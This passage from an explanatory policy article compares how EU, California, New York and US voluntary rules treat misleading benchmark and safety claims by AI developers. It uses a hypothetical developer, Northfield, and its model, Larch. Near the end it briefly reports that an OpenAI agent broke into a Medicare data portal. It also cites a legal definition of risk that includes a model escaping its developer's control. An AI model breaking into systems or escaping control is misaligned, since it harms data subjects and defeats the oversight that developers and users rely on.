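Samwald and colleagues anticipate some of these problems. The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The third condition would also disqualify Larch if Northfield knew that leaked answers had inflated the old score and that Larch was materially more dangerous. But a developer that had never checked for leaks might honestly believe its model qualified.

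### Fines and formal questions

The Act, not the code, provides for fines. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, caps them at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

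The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, withholds requested documents, supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a demand for corrective measures. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% of turnover for failing to comply with requests for information, but the consolidated text applies the 3% ceiling to all these breaches.

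The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Carelessness is enough, whereas research misconduct in the US requires at least recklessness. Suppose the Commission asks Northfield how many times it tested Larch's hacking skills. Northfield answers that it tested 12 variants but omits that it ran each under six settings. A careful company would have noticed that this answer was incomplete.

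The ban on misleading information most clearly covers answers to formal requests. The Commission's summary of the article, which is not legally binding, refers only to "requested" information. If a company sent a misleading model report without a formal request, its lawyers could argue that this ground for a fine did not apply. The Commission might then have to show that the report breached another duty under the Act.

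Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. When setting the amount, the Commission also considers commitments the provider made under the code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may turn to its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. It has also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations. Their reports could reveal discarded results that no outsider could find.

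### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates what developers say about catastrophic risk. The law, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

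The law applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

The ban doesn't cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators added this exception during drafting and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

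The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, and only against developers with revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for each violation is at most 0.2% of the developer's revenue. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the law sets no penalty for them.

If Northfield says that Larch solves 74% of coding tasks, the law almost certainly doesn't apply, because the statement isn't about catastrophic risk. But if it says that Larch can't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, and leaves out a later test that suggested otherwise, it has probably broken the law. If its staff knew about that test, they could hardly claim to have acted in good faith.

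The third case is harder. Northfield makes the same statement after one honest test with a small token budget. Its staff may believe the result, but the attorney general could argue that relying on it was unreasonable, since AISI's researchers have shown that larger budgets can greatly raise some scores. Northfield would have a much better defence if it had stated the budget and described the result as preliminary.

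SB 53 also requires the larger developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and some other information, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require them to publish the number of attempts, the prompts or an account of how they kept test questions out of training.

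### New York's RAISE Act

New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that amended the act, bans the same kinds of misleading statement as California's law, with the same good-faith exception. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

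Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximums were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law doesn't give private citizens a right to sue over violations.

New York also has a new oversight office, which can write further rules and may require companies to report or publish more, including details about evaluations that the law leaves out. The office made its first full-time hire in September, as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit in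 November and was still hiring for it.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Australia may follow with tougher rules. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) describes the government's plans after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal, but these plans do not yet bind any developer.

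### Voluntary standards and the White House accord

The most specific advice on benchmark methods is in NIST AI 800-2, a draft whose comment period closed in March. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer that ignores even a final version faces no penalty from NIST.

NIST's tests on sequestered data, which developers have not seen, would give Northfield a result on new questions. Its best-of-27 score does not provide one. But the programme is voluntary, and a company that expects a disappointing result can choose not to take part.

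The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the clearest guidance on test-set tuning. Its best-practice document of July 2026 suggests how many items to keep unseen until the end and expressly requires a separate set for tuning prompts. The EU code mentions separating training data from test data but does neither. The network's advice is therefore more useful to an engineer, although no regulator enforces it.

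Voluntary advice can still become legally binding. Large developers in California must explain in their published framework how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If Northfield were large enough and wrote in its framework that it followed NIST's guidance, it would have to follow it. The attorney general could seek a penalty if Northfield broke that promise or falsely claimed to have kept it. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

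The White House has also taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026, AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for outside auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

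The auditors may therefore start work before a common standard for audits exists. An auditor checking internal controls could ask whether Northfield keeps test questions out of its training data and records every attempt. But nothing announced so far commits the companies to an audit of their benchmark scores. A company that misses a deadline would break its promise to the government but would not break the law.

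### Scores that serve two purposes

Some benchmark scores appear both on a launch page and in a safety report. A coding benchmark can help sell a model and help show whether the model could automate AI research, an ability that the EU code lists as a possible source of systemic risk. If Northfield uses Larch's coding score as evidence about that risk, it must describe the test conditions to the AI Office. The code doesn't require the same description on the launch page.

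The overlap could still help other regulators. The AI Office must protect confidential information, so a customer or shareholder could not get Northfield's report just by asking for it. But the EU code would have led Northfield to keep detailed records of the test. If the FTC later investigated the launch page as deceptive advertising, it could demand the relevant records from Northfield, which would make it harder for the company to say that nobody knew how many versions it had tried.

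Most scores have no such second purpose. The new rules wouldn't apply to a claim that Larch leads at translation, law questions or friendly conversation, even if the company had trained on the test. They would also do little about a developer submitting a specially tuned variant to Chatbot Arena, unless the developer used the result to make a safety claim.

### Objections to the rules

Critics can fairly call the rules vague. A developer has to decide for itself what is "state of the art", which margin of error is "negligible" and when a statement is "materially" misleading. Two careful lawyers could disagree about whether Northfield may report a safety test without first searching for leaked questions. A company can't be sure how the rules apply until regulators or courts decide some cases.

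Precise rules would soon become outdated. A law that required developers to use SWE-bench Pro, for example, would have forced them to keep using it after OpenAI found it faulty. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is convincing for the choice of benchmark or elicitation method, but weaker for basic facts that developers will need to report for any benchmark, such as the number of attempts or the tasks left out of the score.

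Outside evaluators also depend on the companies they examine, which usually choose them and control their access to the model. The EU code says evaluators should receive the model's reasoning, a version with few safeguards, relevant training data and past test results, but only "as appropriate", so a developer could refuse. Access to the training data would let evaluators search for leaked test questions, which outsiders can seldom do.

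The Commission can appoint its own experts, but there may not be enough of them. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate the most advanced models as very thin. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must also consider any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which could count against its staff even though that experience makes them useful. The AI Office is also short of people, and the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

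Liability may also discourage companies from speaking openly. One objection in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the web forum LessWrong is that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A researcher who might once have discussed a worrying result in an interview could now leave the matter to lawyers.

The good-faith exception reduces this danger, and large developers can't stay completely silent because they must publish summaries of their assessments. But a short, cautious summary is safer for a company than a detailed one, which contains more statements that might turn out to be misleading. The objection therefore has some force against the laws of California and New York, but less against the EU's system, where the AI Office can demand the details in confidence and the Commission can fine a company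 for an incomplete answer as well as a false one.
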